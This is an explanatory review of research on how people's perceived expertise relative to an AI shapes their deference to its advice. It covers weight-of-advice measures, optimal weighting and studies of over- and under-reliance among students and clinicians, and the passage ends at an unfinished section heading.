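# How perceived expertise relative to an AI affects user deference and disclosure of model limits

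## How relative expertise shapes advice-taking

In advice-taking, a person who already has a view on a question learns another answer and decides how far to move toward it. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1990s, at first with human advisers, and researchers now use the same methods to study people who consult AI systems. Relative expertise, the difference in competence between the adviser and the person receiving the advice, explains much of what they have found.

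Suppose a homeowner and a builder each guess that a kitchen renovation will take 20 working days, then ask a chatbot, which tells them both 30. The homeowner's guess came from a neighbour's story, while the builder has fitted a couple of hundred kitchens. The homeowner should probably move most of the way to 30, but the builder has good reason to raise the estimate only slightly.

People can't observe competence directly, so they act on perceived expertise, which is how competent they believe they or an adviser are. A builder who has worked on two hundred kitchens may be worse at estimating than that experience suggests, and a homeowner may feel like a builder after watching renovation videos. Either may also misjudge a chatbot. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models produce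 false statements as fluently as true ones. Drawing on earlier models of reliance, the paper lists three influences on the decision to rely on an AI: how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. The actual competence of the person and the AI then determines how well the decision turns out.

Some researchers identify experts by measured accuracy, others by profession or self-rating. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, use self-rating and warn that the "experts" in their experiment may have no credentials.

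### Measuring how far people move

In the standard experiment, called the judge-advisor design, a participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees the answer of an "advisor", and may then revise. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) traces the framework to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). *Trust is a two way street* reports that Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) used it to study trust, and found that people who trusted their advisor more were more likely to take the advice and felt more confident after using it.

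The first answer matters because agreement alone is poor evidence of influence. A person whose final answer matches the AI's may have thought so all along, and an experimenter who never asked beforehand cannot tell. With both answers on record, and the advice between them, the experimenter can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

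If the homeowner moves from 20 days to 24 after seeing the chatbot's 30, the weight is (24 − 20)/(30 − 20), or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It falls below 0 when somebody moves away from the advice and rises above 1 when they overshoot it, though this is rare. For questions with no numerical answer, researchers usually count how often people switch answers.

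### What people do with advice from other people

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates to estimate the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw the questions again, with their own first estimate and another student's, which a computer had drawn at random from an earlier pool, and could revise their answers. They earned a bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, and they were not told the correct answers during the study.

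Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.27. The advisers were students much like the participants and, if anything, slightly more accurate (off by 49.6 years on average, against 56.1), so something close to an even split would have served participants better. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight was 0.44. Of the 30 participants, 28 averaged below 0.5. Individual weights varied widely, though, with 58% at 0.3 or less and 22% at 0.7 or more.

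Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term egocentric discounting for people's tendency to give their own opinions more weight than advice. Their participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. People also discount advice that doesn't come from a person. Yaniv cites a 1995 forecasting experiment by Lim and O'Connor, in which participants gave their own forecasts about twice the weight of a statistical one.

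More knowledgeable people discounted advice more heavily. When Yaniv split the students at the median by the accuracy of their first answers, the more knowledgeable half gave the advice a weight of 0.20 and the less knowledgeable half 0.33. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, the computer chose advice that was at a near, intermediate or far distance from each person's first estimate. The more knowledgeable half gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17. The less knowledgeable half showed no such decline, with weights of 0.44 for near advice and 0.49 for far. Advice reduced their average error by 27%, compared with 6% for the more knowledgeable half.

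Yaniv attributes the discounting to access to reasons. People can recall the evidence behind their own estimate but see only the adviser's number, so their own answer feels better supported, and the more they know, the more support they find. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, doubt that this fully explains discounting, since other experimenters have found it in novel situations where people had about as little evidence for their own answer as for the advice. If Yaniv is right, people should discount a chatbot's advice less than they discounted a bare date from another student, because chatbots usually give reasons with their answers.

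Wang and Du's own account has two parts, confidence in one's first answer and trust in the advice. They had people estimate the number of coins in photographs of a glass. In their first experiment, with 50 participants, the average weight was 0.24, and the two attitudes together accounted for about half of the variation between people. They then tried to move each attitude separately:

- **Confidence.** Some of 94 participants saw blurred photographs and the rest clear ones. The blur lowered people's confidence and left their trust in the adviser alone. The weight was 0.45 with blurred photographs and 0.36 with clear ones.
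- **Trust.** Another 104 participants heard either that the adviser had trained for the task or that the adviser was an untrained person of average accuracy. Their confidence in themselves hardly differed, but the weight was 0.51 for the "expert" and 0.20 for the "novice".

The second gap is large, but the label does not explain all of it. The expert's estimates were more accurate and closer to participants' initial guesses. The difference remained after Wang and Du adjusted for how far the advice was from those guesses, but they could not separate the effect of the label from that of the advice's quality in the same way.

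The effect in the blurred-photograph study is modest and only just statistically significant by the usual threshold, but it matters because the best-known evidence that people take more advice on hard tasks, Gino and Moore (2007), is in doubt. In Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, a web page about where that paper's data came from, co-author Don Moore writes that he believes Francesca Gino collected and analysed the data, that he never had access to the raw files, and that a replication failed to confirm the results. He is unsure what to think of the paper's claims. It remains plausible that people rely more on advice when a task is difficult, and Wang and Du's result supports this, but the evidence is weaker than the number of citations implies.

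People can also take less advice when their confidence rises without any gain in competence. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time work, and asked their co-workers how readily they took advice. They then ran three advice-taking studies and, in two of them, manipulated how powerful people felt. People who felt more powerful were more confident in their judgements and took less advice, and in the last study their final answers were also less accurate. Feeling powerful gave them no new knowledge of the questions, so it raised their perceived expertise without changing their actual expertise.

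This bears on a common claim in research on AI advice, that experts resist it mainly because they feel competent. Wolczynski and colleagues make this claim, citing See and colleagues, Gino and Moore, and Yaniv, but only See and colleagues directly support it. Yaniv's groups differed in how accurate they were, and he did not sort them by how accurate they felt. The claim may well be right, and Wang and Du's confidence ratings are further evidence for it. But an expert who gives advice little weight because their own answer is better is behaving sensibly, provided the advice deserved no more weight than that.

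### How much weight advice deserves

*Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on these experiments, points out that the same weight on advice can be too low in one study and about right in another, depending on how good the adviser was. Weighting one's own opinion and the advice equally is sensible when the adviser is equally skilled, but already discounts the advice when the adviser is an expert.

Bednarik and Schultze work out the benchmark for the simplest case. Assume that the user's estimate and the adviser's are both unbiased, so that neither runs systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent. Write the spread of each party's errors as a variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the user gives the advice a weight *w*, the error variance of the final estimate is

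(1 − *w*)² × user's variance + *w*² × adviser's variance

and this is smallest when

*w* = user's variance / (user's variance + adviser's variance).

Advice therefore deserves more weight when the user is less accurate and the adviser is more accurate. If the homeowner's guesses about kitchens have a standard deviation of 10 days and the chatbot's answers have one of 5, the variances are 100 and 25, and the best weight for the chatbot's answer is 100/125, or 0.8. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.04 × 100 + 0.64 × 25 = 20, which is lower than the chatbot's 25.

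However, the homeowner does not know these figures and will apply the formula, or more realistically a similar intuition, to their beliefs about them. The table shows how accurate the final estimate is when those beliefs are wrong.

| What the homeowner believes or does | Weight on the chatbot | Error variance | Standard deviation, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges both correctly | 0.80 | 20 | 4.5 |
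| Thinks their own error is 5 days | 0.50 | 31.25 | 5.6 |
| Thinks the chatbot's error is 2.5 days | 0.94 | 22.5 | 4.7 |
| Ignores the chatbot | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Adopts the chatbot's answer | 1 | 25 | 5 |

Each of the two mistaken beliefs distorts the ratio between the variances by a factor of four, one in the homeowner's favour and one in the chatbot's. A homeowner who overrates themselves adds 11.25 to the variance of their final estimate and would have done better to copy the chatbot. Overrating the chatbot adds only about 2.5.

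Whether overrating or underrating an AI is the safer error depends on who is actually better, and the sizes of the losses depend on the numbers chosen. If the builder's standard deviation is 2.5 days and the chatbot's is still 5, the builder does best by giving the chatbot's answer a weight of 0.2, for a variance of 5. A builder who thinks the chatbot is equally good will average the two estimates and get a variance of 7.8, which is worse than the 6.25 from not asking. A builder who overestimates their own relative accuracy by the same factor of four, measured as a ratio of variances, adds only about 0.6 to the minimum variance.

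The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best weight, so small departures add little error. This helps explain why the students in Yaniv's first experiment would have reduced their errors by only 3 to 6%, a statistically insignificant difference, if they had given the advice 0.17 more weight on every question, which would have brought them to the best average. They had already gained most of the benefit by considering a second opinion at all. Underweighting advice in the same way would add more error with a better adviser. If the homeowner gave the chatbot the weight that Yaniv's students gave each other, 0.27, the variance would be about 55, compared with 20 at the best weight.

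The formula also gives a rough check on whether Yaniv's more knowledgeable students were right to discount advice more. Using average errors in place of standard deviations, the more knowledgeable half should have given the advice a weight of about 0.47 but gave it 0.20, and the less knowledgeable half should have given it about 0.64 but gave it 0.33. The difference between the groups was in the right direction and about the right size, but both groups gave the advice too little weight.

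Real advice can break either assumption. Independence is less likely to hold with AI, because a user may have formed their first guess from the same sort of web page the model was trained on. If the homeowner's errors and the chatbot's have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the chatbot rises from 0.8 to 1, so the homeowner's own guess adds nothing. If the same bias makes both estimates too low, their average will also be too low.

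People who don't have a good idea of the variances can use simpler rules. Bednarik and Schultze's equations imply that averaging the two estimates equally beats relying entirely on the better party unless one variance is more than three times the other. They also find that weighting by perceived ability usually beats both rules if the person roughly knows the difference in ability, and that equal weighting is safer when the difference is small or hard to detect. With a chatbot, the difference is often hard to detect. *Trust is a two way street* notes that people see human advisers who sound confident as more accurate, even though confidence and accuracy are only weakly related. A chatbot's hedges and apparent credibility may affect users similarly.

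### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Many questions, such as whether a wall is load-bearing, have no intermediate answer, so a user who disagrees with a chatbot must either keep their first answer or switch to the chatbot's. If one of the two answers is right, there are four possible outcomes: the user keeps a right answer, keeps a wrong one, switches from wrong to right, or switches from right to wrong.

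| | User keeps their own answer | User switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **User was right, AI is wrong** | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| **User was wrong, AI is right** | Under-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues define appropriate reliance as both taking the AI's advice where it helps and declining it where it does not. These terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. The two can differ, as when someone short of time acts on an answer they do not much trust.

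Judging a user requires both rows of the table, because accepting everything gives a perfect score on the cases where the AI is right, and accepting nothing gives a perfect score on the cases where it is wrong. The table doesn't cover cases where the user and the AI agree on a wrong answer, and it is hard to apply to a long chatbot reply that is right in parts.

Even sensible users will over-rely or under-rely on the chatbot some of the time. Suppose the chatbot judges 90% of walls correctly, the homeowner 60% and the builder 95%, with independent errors. When the homeowner and the chatbot disagree, the chatbot is right about 86% of the time, so the homeowner does best to defer, and over-relies in the other 14% of disagreements. When the builder and the chatbot disagree, the chatbot is right only about 32% of the time, so the builder does best to hold firm, and under-relies in that 32%. Neither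 can improve on this by learning more about who is more competent overall, because they would need to know which particular answers are doubtful.

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logical reasoning problems with advice from an AI system. People who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than the others did, and did worse as a result. A tutorial that showed people the correct answers and explained their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. Among those who had overestimated themselves, reliance improved somewhat, but not by a statistically significant amount.

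People who had underrated their own performance relied on the AI better than people who had judged themselves accurately, as one would expect if the AI was the stronger party. After a tutorial corrected their self-assessments, their reliance and their performance both got worse. He and colleagues suspect that these people came to think they were better than the AI once they learned how well they had really done.

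## Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI

To compare themselves with an AI, people must judge both their own ability and the AI's. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked participants for both judgments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. The task was event planning, which has no single right answer and lets people use as much or as little of an AI's suggestion as they like.

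In Study 1, 200 Americans planned a staff retreat, an office open day for job candidates, a camping weekend and a dinner party. They could click a button next to the box where they typed each plan to get advice from GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. Nobody could edit the prompt, so everyone who asked about the retreat got the same suggestions. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

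Before each event, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in planning it, in the AI's information, and in working with the AI. They answered the same questions in the past tense after handing in the plan. The two ratings of the AI were so highly correlated that Colombatto and colleagues merged them. People who had not used the AI had to guess how they would have felt about it.

The weight of advice needs numerical answers, so it doesn't work for a dinner party plan. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by the cosine similarity between the AI's text and the participant's. This method turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares the vectors' directions. Closely matching texts score near 1 and unrelated texts score near 0. Participants didn't write a plan before seeing the advice, so some of the similarity reflects what they would have written anyway.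 That share is probably small, because 53% of the plans written after asking for advice scored above 0.8, compared with 5% of the plans by people who declined it.

The experimenters had also deleted an important step from each of the AI's answers. The missing steps were catering for the retreat, presentations for the open day, transport for the camping trip, and inviting guests to the dinner party.

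### Who asked for advice

Participants asked for advice on 81% of events. Of the 200, 126 asked every time and 16 never did. With one standard deviation more confidence in the AI, the odds of a request rose about fivefold, and with one standard deviation more self-confidence, they fell to about a fifth. This is roughly what we would expect if people act on the difference between the two. The pattern may not hold for every task. Colombatto and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, in which self-confidence mattered and confidence in the AI mostly did not. They suggest that a chess move alone gives people little information for judging the AI.

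Confidence predicted much less once people had the advice. Each additional standard deviation of self-confidence was associated with a similarity score 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and each additional standard deviation of confidence in the AI with a score 0.02 higher. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that confidence affects how far people rely on advice as well as whether they ask for it. The directions of these differences fit that conclusion, but the differences are very small, perhaps partly because many of the people with the least confidence in the AI never asked for advice and so were not included in this analysis.

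None of this shows that confidence caused the requests. Participants who enjoy planning parties may rate their own ability highly and also want to do the work themselves, while those who just want to finish the study may rate the AI highly but press the button for convenience.

### What the advice changed

In Study 2, 300 new participants were randomly assigned to see the AI's suggestions for the second and third events or to see none. This design can show how advice affects confidence, but not how confidence affects people's use of advice, because the experimenters did not vary participants' confidence beforehand.

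Seeing the advice made people about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident in the AI than people who started with the same confidence but did not see it. Nobody had told them whether their plans were any good, and the advice now lacked three important steps for each event, so the extra confidence must have come from how the advice looked.

The result for self-confidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice, although Colombatto and colleagues write that advice "causally boosts" people's confidence in themselves. Advice did affect how closely people's ratings after the task followed their ratings before it, but this effect was only just significant. With advice, people who had started out unsure finished slightly more confident than similar people without it, and those who had started out very sure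 finished slightly less confident, so advice seems to have evened out confidence more than it raised it. For the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, neither group's confidence depended on whether they had seen advice earlier.

In Study 1, people who declined advice gained more self-confidence than people who asked for it. People in Study 2 who had no advice showed no such gain, so the decision to decline may itself have mattered. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may have been justifying their choice to themselves, or that finishing without help showed them they could.

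The advice made people less likely to include the deleted steps. In Study 1, people who asked for advice left out the deleted step about 85% of the time, but people who declined it also left it out about 70% of the time, so most of the omissions were of things people tend to forget anyway. In Study 2, which assigned the advice at random, people with advice included 18% of the deleted steps and people without it included 25%. The advice therefore caused that drop, perhaps because a long, tidy list looks finished.

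The advice still made the plans more complete overall. In Study 2, plans written with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for plans written without it. GPT-4 also did the scoring. The advice gave people many steps they would not have thought of, though it led them to leave out a few they would have included on their own.

Confidence in the AI did not predict who left out the deleted steps in either study. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to ask for its advice, but the results show no sign that they checked it less than other users did.

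### People who overrate themselves

In a logic experiment, He and colleagues linked overrating oneself with relying less on an AI. They measured both over a round of six questions. Participants answered each question before and after seeing the AI's answer, which the experimenters had set to be right on four of the six. Participants then estimated how many of their final answers were right.

People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged their scores correctly and 50% for people who underestimated them. The overestimators' final answers were right 45% of the time, compared with 61% for those who judged correctly and 72% for the underestimators. He et al. conclude that an inflated view of oneself leads to under-reliance on the AI.

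The causation could also run the other way, because rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, and a lower score can turn the same self-estimate into an overestimate. If two people each believe they got four questions right, but one accepted the AI's good advice and got four while the other rejected it and got two, He and colleagues would class only the second as overestimating, although their self-estimates were the same. Collecting self-estimates before giving the advice would have avoided this problem.

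The evidence on the tutorial, which corrected people's mistakes, has a similar weakness. The tutorial covered four questions, and participants then answered six more. Among people who had misjudged their scores on the first six questions, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, but fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves.

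Some of this would have happened without any tutorial. With only six questions, luck matters a lot, and people who were lucky are likely to have scored better than they think. Their next scores will tend to be lower, and the reverse is true of unlucky people, an effect called regression to the mean. He et al. could have allowed for this by comparing each group with similar people who had no tutorial, but they report no such comparison. They did compare everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, and found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance. They suggest that the benefit to one group and the harm to the other cancelled out. This is possible, but regression to the mean would produce the same results.

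The results also count against He and colleagues' suspicion that people who had underestimated themselves came to feel superior to the AI. If they had, they should have switched to its answers less often, but their switching rate hardly changed, at 47% before the tutorial and 48% after. They should also have kept their right answers more often when the AI gave a wrong one, but that rate fell from 72% to 30%. Each person saw at most two wrong pieces of advice per round, so these percentages are rough, but they fit bad luck better than a new sense of superiority.

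### People who overrate the AI

People can misjudge the AI as well as themselves. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult GPT-4o, another OpenAI model since replaced, at least once per problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems correctly but thought they had solved 16.5. The model alone averaged 13.7, so working with people did not improve on its average score.

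Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants to estimate how many of the 20 problems the AI would have solved alone and how many they would have solved without it. On average, they guessed 17.7 for the AI and 11.6 for themselves. People in an earlier study who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.5, which suggests that participants overrated themselves by about two problems. They overrated the AI by about four. They were right that the AI was better, but they thought the gap was six problems when it was closer to four. A current model would probably solve nearly all 20, so the same estimate of the AI might be about right today.

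They were also poor at telling which of their answers to doubt. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. If one right and one wrong answer were picked from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People need to be able to tell when they are likely to be wrong if they are to do better than always deferring to a better adviser.

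The second study by Fernandes and colleagues does not support the headline of Aalto University's press release about their research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. In that study, they offered 452 people a bonus for judging their scores accurately. People with ChatGPT estimated 17.1 and got 13.3, while people without it estimated 13.6 and got 9.7. Both groups overestimated by almost four problems. The AI raised scores and self-estimates by about the same amount. The first study had found a larger bias among AI users, but its comparison group came from a different experiment.

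The press release also reports that higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence. In the first study, Fernandes and colleagues gave participants a three-part questionnaire on technical understanding of AI, critical appraisal of it and practical use. Only technical understanding correlated significantly with larger overestimates, and the correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimates. Participants rated their own literacy, so a general tendency to rate oneself highly could explain the whole correlation.

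Teaching people about AI does not necessarily make them worse at judging themselves. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson in AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. However, it also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short lesson failed to reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

### Who the adviser is

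An experimenter can change an adviser's standing more easily than a participant's opinion of themselves. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles, some partly or wholly written by GPT-2, an early language model. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. In sessions in 2023 and 2024, with 87 students, the advice came from either GPT-4 or another student in the session. In three more sessions in 2025, with 133 students, the advice came from GPT-4, students from the earlier sessions, or academic linguists.

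| Adviser | Sessions | Weight of advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

An accuracy of 1 means a perfect estimate, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.60. ChatGPT and the students gave almost equally accurate advice, but participants gave ChatGPT's advice far more weight. In 2025 they gave the most weight to the linguists, whose advice was the least accurate. Unlike the students, the linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate. Participants could not see how accurate any of the advice was, so it makes sense that they relied on reputation.

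Judging ChatGPT by its reputation did not hurt participants much. Their own first estimates scored about 0.70, so by the formula for the best weight, they should have given both ChatGPT and the other students a weight of slightly more than half. They gave ChatGPT close to that but gave the other students too little. They probably gave the linguists a little too much.

Fu and Hanaki used real advice from each source, so the advice varied along with the adviser's identity. Two sets of estimates can be equally accurate on average but differ in how extreme they are or how far they are from a student's first estimate, and both differences could affect how much weight students give them. A cleaner test attaches different labels to the same advice. Fu and Hanaki cite an experiment of this kind by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in which people were more likely to take advice labelled as an AI's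 than identical advice labelled as another person's. They also cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who found no general preference for AI over peers in numerical estimation. The effect of the label "AI" probably depends on whether people think AI is good at the task.

### Does perceived relative expertise cause reliance?

Researchers often write as though perceived expertise affects deference, but many of the studies behind this claim only measured perceived expertise. The table also includes two sets of experiments with human advisers, by Wang and Du and by See and colleagues, because these experiments manipulated perceived expertise.

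| Study | What the experimenters varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues, Study 1 | Nothing relevant to confidence | Both kinds of confidence predicted requests for advice |
| Colombatto and colleagues, Study 2 | Whether people saw advice | Advice raised confidence in the AI |
| He and colleagues | Whether people had a tutorial | No significant overall effect on reliance |
| Fernandes and colleagues, second study | Whether people used ChatGPT | Higher scores, with similar overestimation |
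| Fu and Hanaki | Who gave the advice | More weight on ChatGPT and linguists than on students |
| Wang and Du | Blurred photographs; whether the adviser had training | More weight on advice in both cases |
| See and colleagues | How powerful people felt | Less weight on advice among people who felt powerful |

The evidence is stronger that people's opinions of the adviser affect their use of its advice. Fu and Hanaki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, and Wang and Du all changed who the advice appeared to come from, and people's use of it also changed. The effects were large in Fu and Hanaki's and Wang and Du's experiments, but the advice itself also differed in both.

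The experiments with human advisers point in the expected direction for people's opinions of themselves, but blurring the photographs had only a modest effect, and making people feel powerful may change more than their confidence. The results with AI are mostly correlations. The tutorial used by He and colleagues came closest to changing people's opinions of themselves, but it also taught them about the task and showed them the AI making mistakes, so even a clear effect on reliance would have been hard to interpret. Colombatto and colleagues cite a more direct attempt by Ma and colleagues (2024), who tried to correct people's confidence in their own answers, for instance by having them think of each answer as a bet. This could improve people's reliance on an AI in simple choices, but it was not enough on its own.

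## Professionals given AI advice

Researchers often describe experts as too reluctant to take a machine's advice and novices as too willing. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020), for example, summarises earlier work as showing that people who see themselves as experts often reject a system's advice, while inexperienced people often overestimate how correct it is. Counting how often each group follows the AI isn't enough to test this, since experts usually have better answers of their own.

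### National security professionals

The best-known evidence about experts comes from a paper older than chatbots, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which studied how people treat the same advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both labels were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 0.30 when they thought people had.

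Logg and colleagues then recruited 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Both groups guessed the man's weight and estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally give notice of leaving the EU by mid-2017.

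The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the roughly 0.30 typical in advice-taking experiments. They seem to have resisted advice in general rather than algorithms in particular.

Logg and colleagues conclude that this resistance made the professionals less accurate. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which measures squared error. The professionals and the public were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the professionals were less accurate than the public when it was labelled as an algorithm's.

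However, this conclusion depends on only three events, and the advice about them was poor on average. It scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on sanctions, so anyone who copied it every time would have averaged 0.68, worse than answering 50% throughout. Tesla missed the threshold by only 3,770 cars, and the advice would have scored 1.28 on that question if the company had reached it. The professionals clearly took less advice than the public did, but three forecasts are too few to show that this is generally a mistake.

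### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

A much larger experiment measured how AI advice changed the accuracy of each of 140 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a fractured rib, they estimated the percent chance that the patient had it. For some cases, they also saw probabilities from CheXpert, an image-recognition model that gave no reasons. Most radiologists read different patients' X-rays with and without the AI, but 33 read the same X-rays both ways, at least two weeks apart.

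The researchers took the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. If the specialists' average was 95 and a radiologist said 80, the radiologist's error was 15 points. The AI's effect on a radiologist was the radiologist's average error without it minus their average error with it, so a positive number means the AI helped.

Luck alone would make the AI look helpful to some radiologists and harmful to others. To allow for this, the researchers adjusted each radiologist's result towards the group average, with larger adjustments for noisier results. Large differences remained. The AI made almost no difference overall, but the half of the radiologists who gained most from it improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by an average of 0.36.

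Neither years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology nor previous use of AI tools reliably predicted which half a radiologist belonged to. When the researchers combined all three into one prediction, the radiologists they expected to benefit more gained 0.07 points, and those they expected to benefit less gained 0.09. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) also found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the experience of 61 dermatologists and how much they gained when the AI explained its predictions.

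Radiologists' skill didn't reliably predict how much the AI helped them either. The researchers measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another. When they used the same cases for both, the weaker radiologists appeared to gain more, but this was regression to the mean, which also makes the tutorial results of He and colleagues harder to interpret. Other reports that AI helps the weakest readers most may contain the same error.

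The AI's accuracy mattered far more. When its probability was within 20 points of the specialists', radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by about 17 points. AI errors that large were rare, but they show that trained radiologists sometimes make serious errors by following an AI. Overestimates also did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

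This experiment provides better evidence about who benefits from advice than about who defers to it, because a veteran who ignores all advice and a newcomer who accepts good and bad advice alike could both end up with no net gain. It also provides little evidence about how novices behave, since every participant was a radiologist.

### Doctors who reject good advice and accept bad advice

Jussupow and colleagues asked 47 novices (medical students and doctors in their first year of clinical work) to decide from lung scans whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant made one diagnosis alone, one with correct AI advice and one with incorrect advice. They were right 77% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 55% with incorrect advice.

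Participants spoke their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could often tell what they had thought before considering the advice. Of the 44 participants included in the analysis of incorrect advice, 36 first leaned towards the right diagnosis but only 24 finally gave it, so at least 12 abandoned a right answer. When the advice was correct, eight participants first leaned towards a wrong diagnosis, and at least four of them changed their minds. Participants who resisted incorrect advice did not rate their own expertise higher than those who followed it.

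Deferring was a reasonable choice for the 12, because Jussupow and colleagues had told everyone that the AI was 90% accurate. If that had been true, and its errors had been independent of the novices' own, the AI would have been right in about 73% of its disagreements with them. In the experiment, however, its advice was wrong half the time.

Experienced doctors also follow bad advice. Jussupow and colleagues cite a 2004 mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Jussupow's team also ran an experiment with 12 radiologists who had about nine years' experience on average, but that sample is too small to give reliable error rates.

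In everyday practice, specialists may disregard a system altogether. In a field study published in 2022, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a large US hospital. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' judgements and came without explanations. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the results in their decisions, and they worked to understand the differences. Those in the other two largely relied on their own judgement. This counts as under-reliance only where the tool was right, which is hard to establish during ordinary hospital work.

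*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, February 2026) reanalysed four studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, distinguishing agreement with an AI from influence by it. Clinicians' decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but its influence on the quality of their decisions varied widely. It was greatest for X-rays. For MRI scans, clinicians showed strong "self-anchoring", meaning that the odds that they wrongly kept their own answer were about seven times the odds that they rightly switched. The studies differed in their AI systems and participants as well as the type of scan, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference. Still, the result suggests that one group of clinicians can under-rely on an AI while another makes good use of one.

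Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) give the clearest count of both kinds of error in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and answers questions with citations, and ran it on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight language model. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, nearly half with at least ten years' experience after residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could then revise their own.

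Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The specialists switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own 65% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. They therefore under-relied and over-relied on CORA in a little over a third of the respective cases.

The citations seem to have strongly influenced whether physicians accepted CORA's answers. When physicians thought at least one citation supported its answer, they accepted 77% of its corrections, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when CORA was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 where they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources generously. Even so,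 specialists can clearly be misled by a wrong answer that looks well supported.

### How explanations affect the public and doctors

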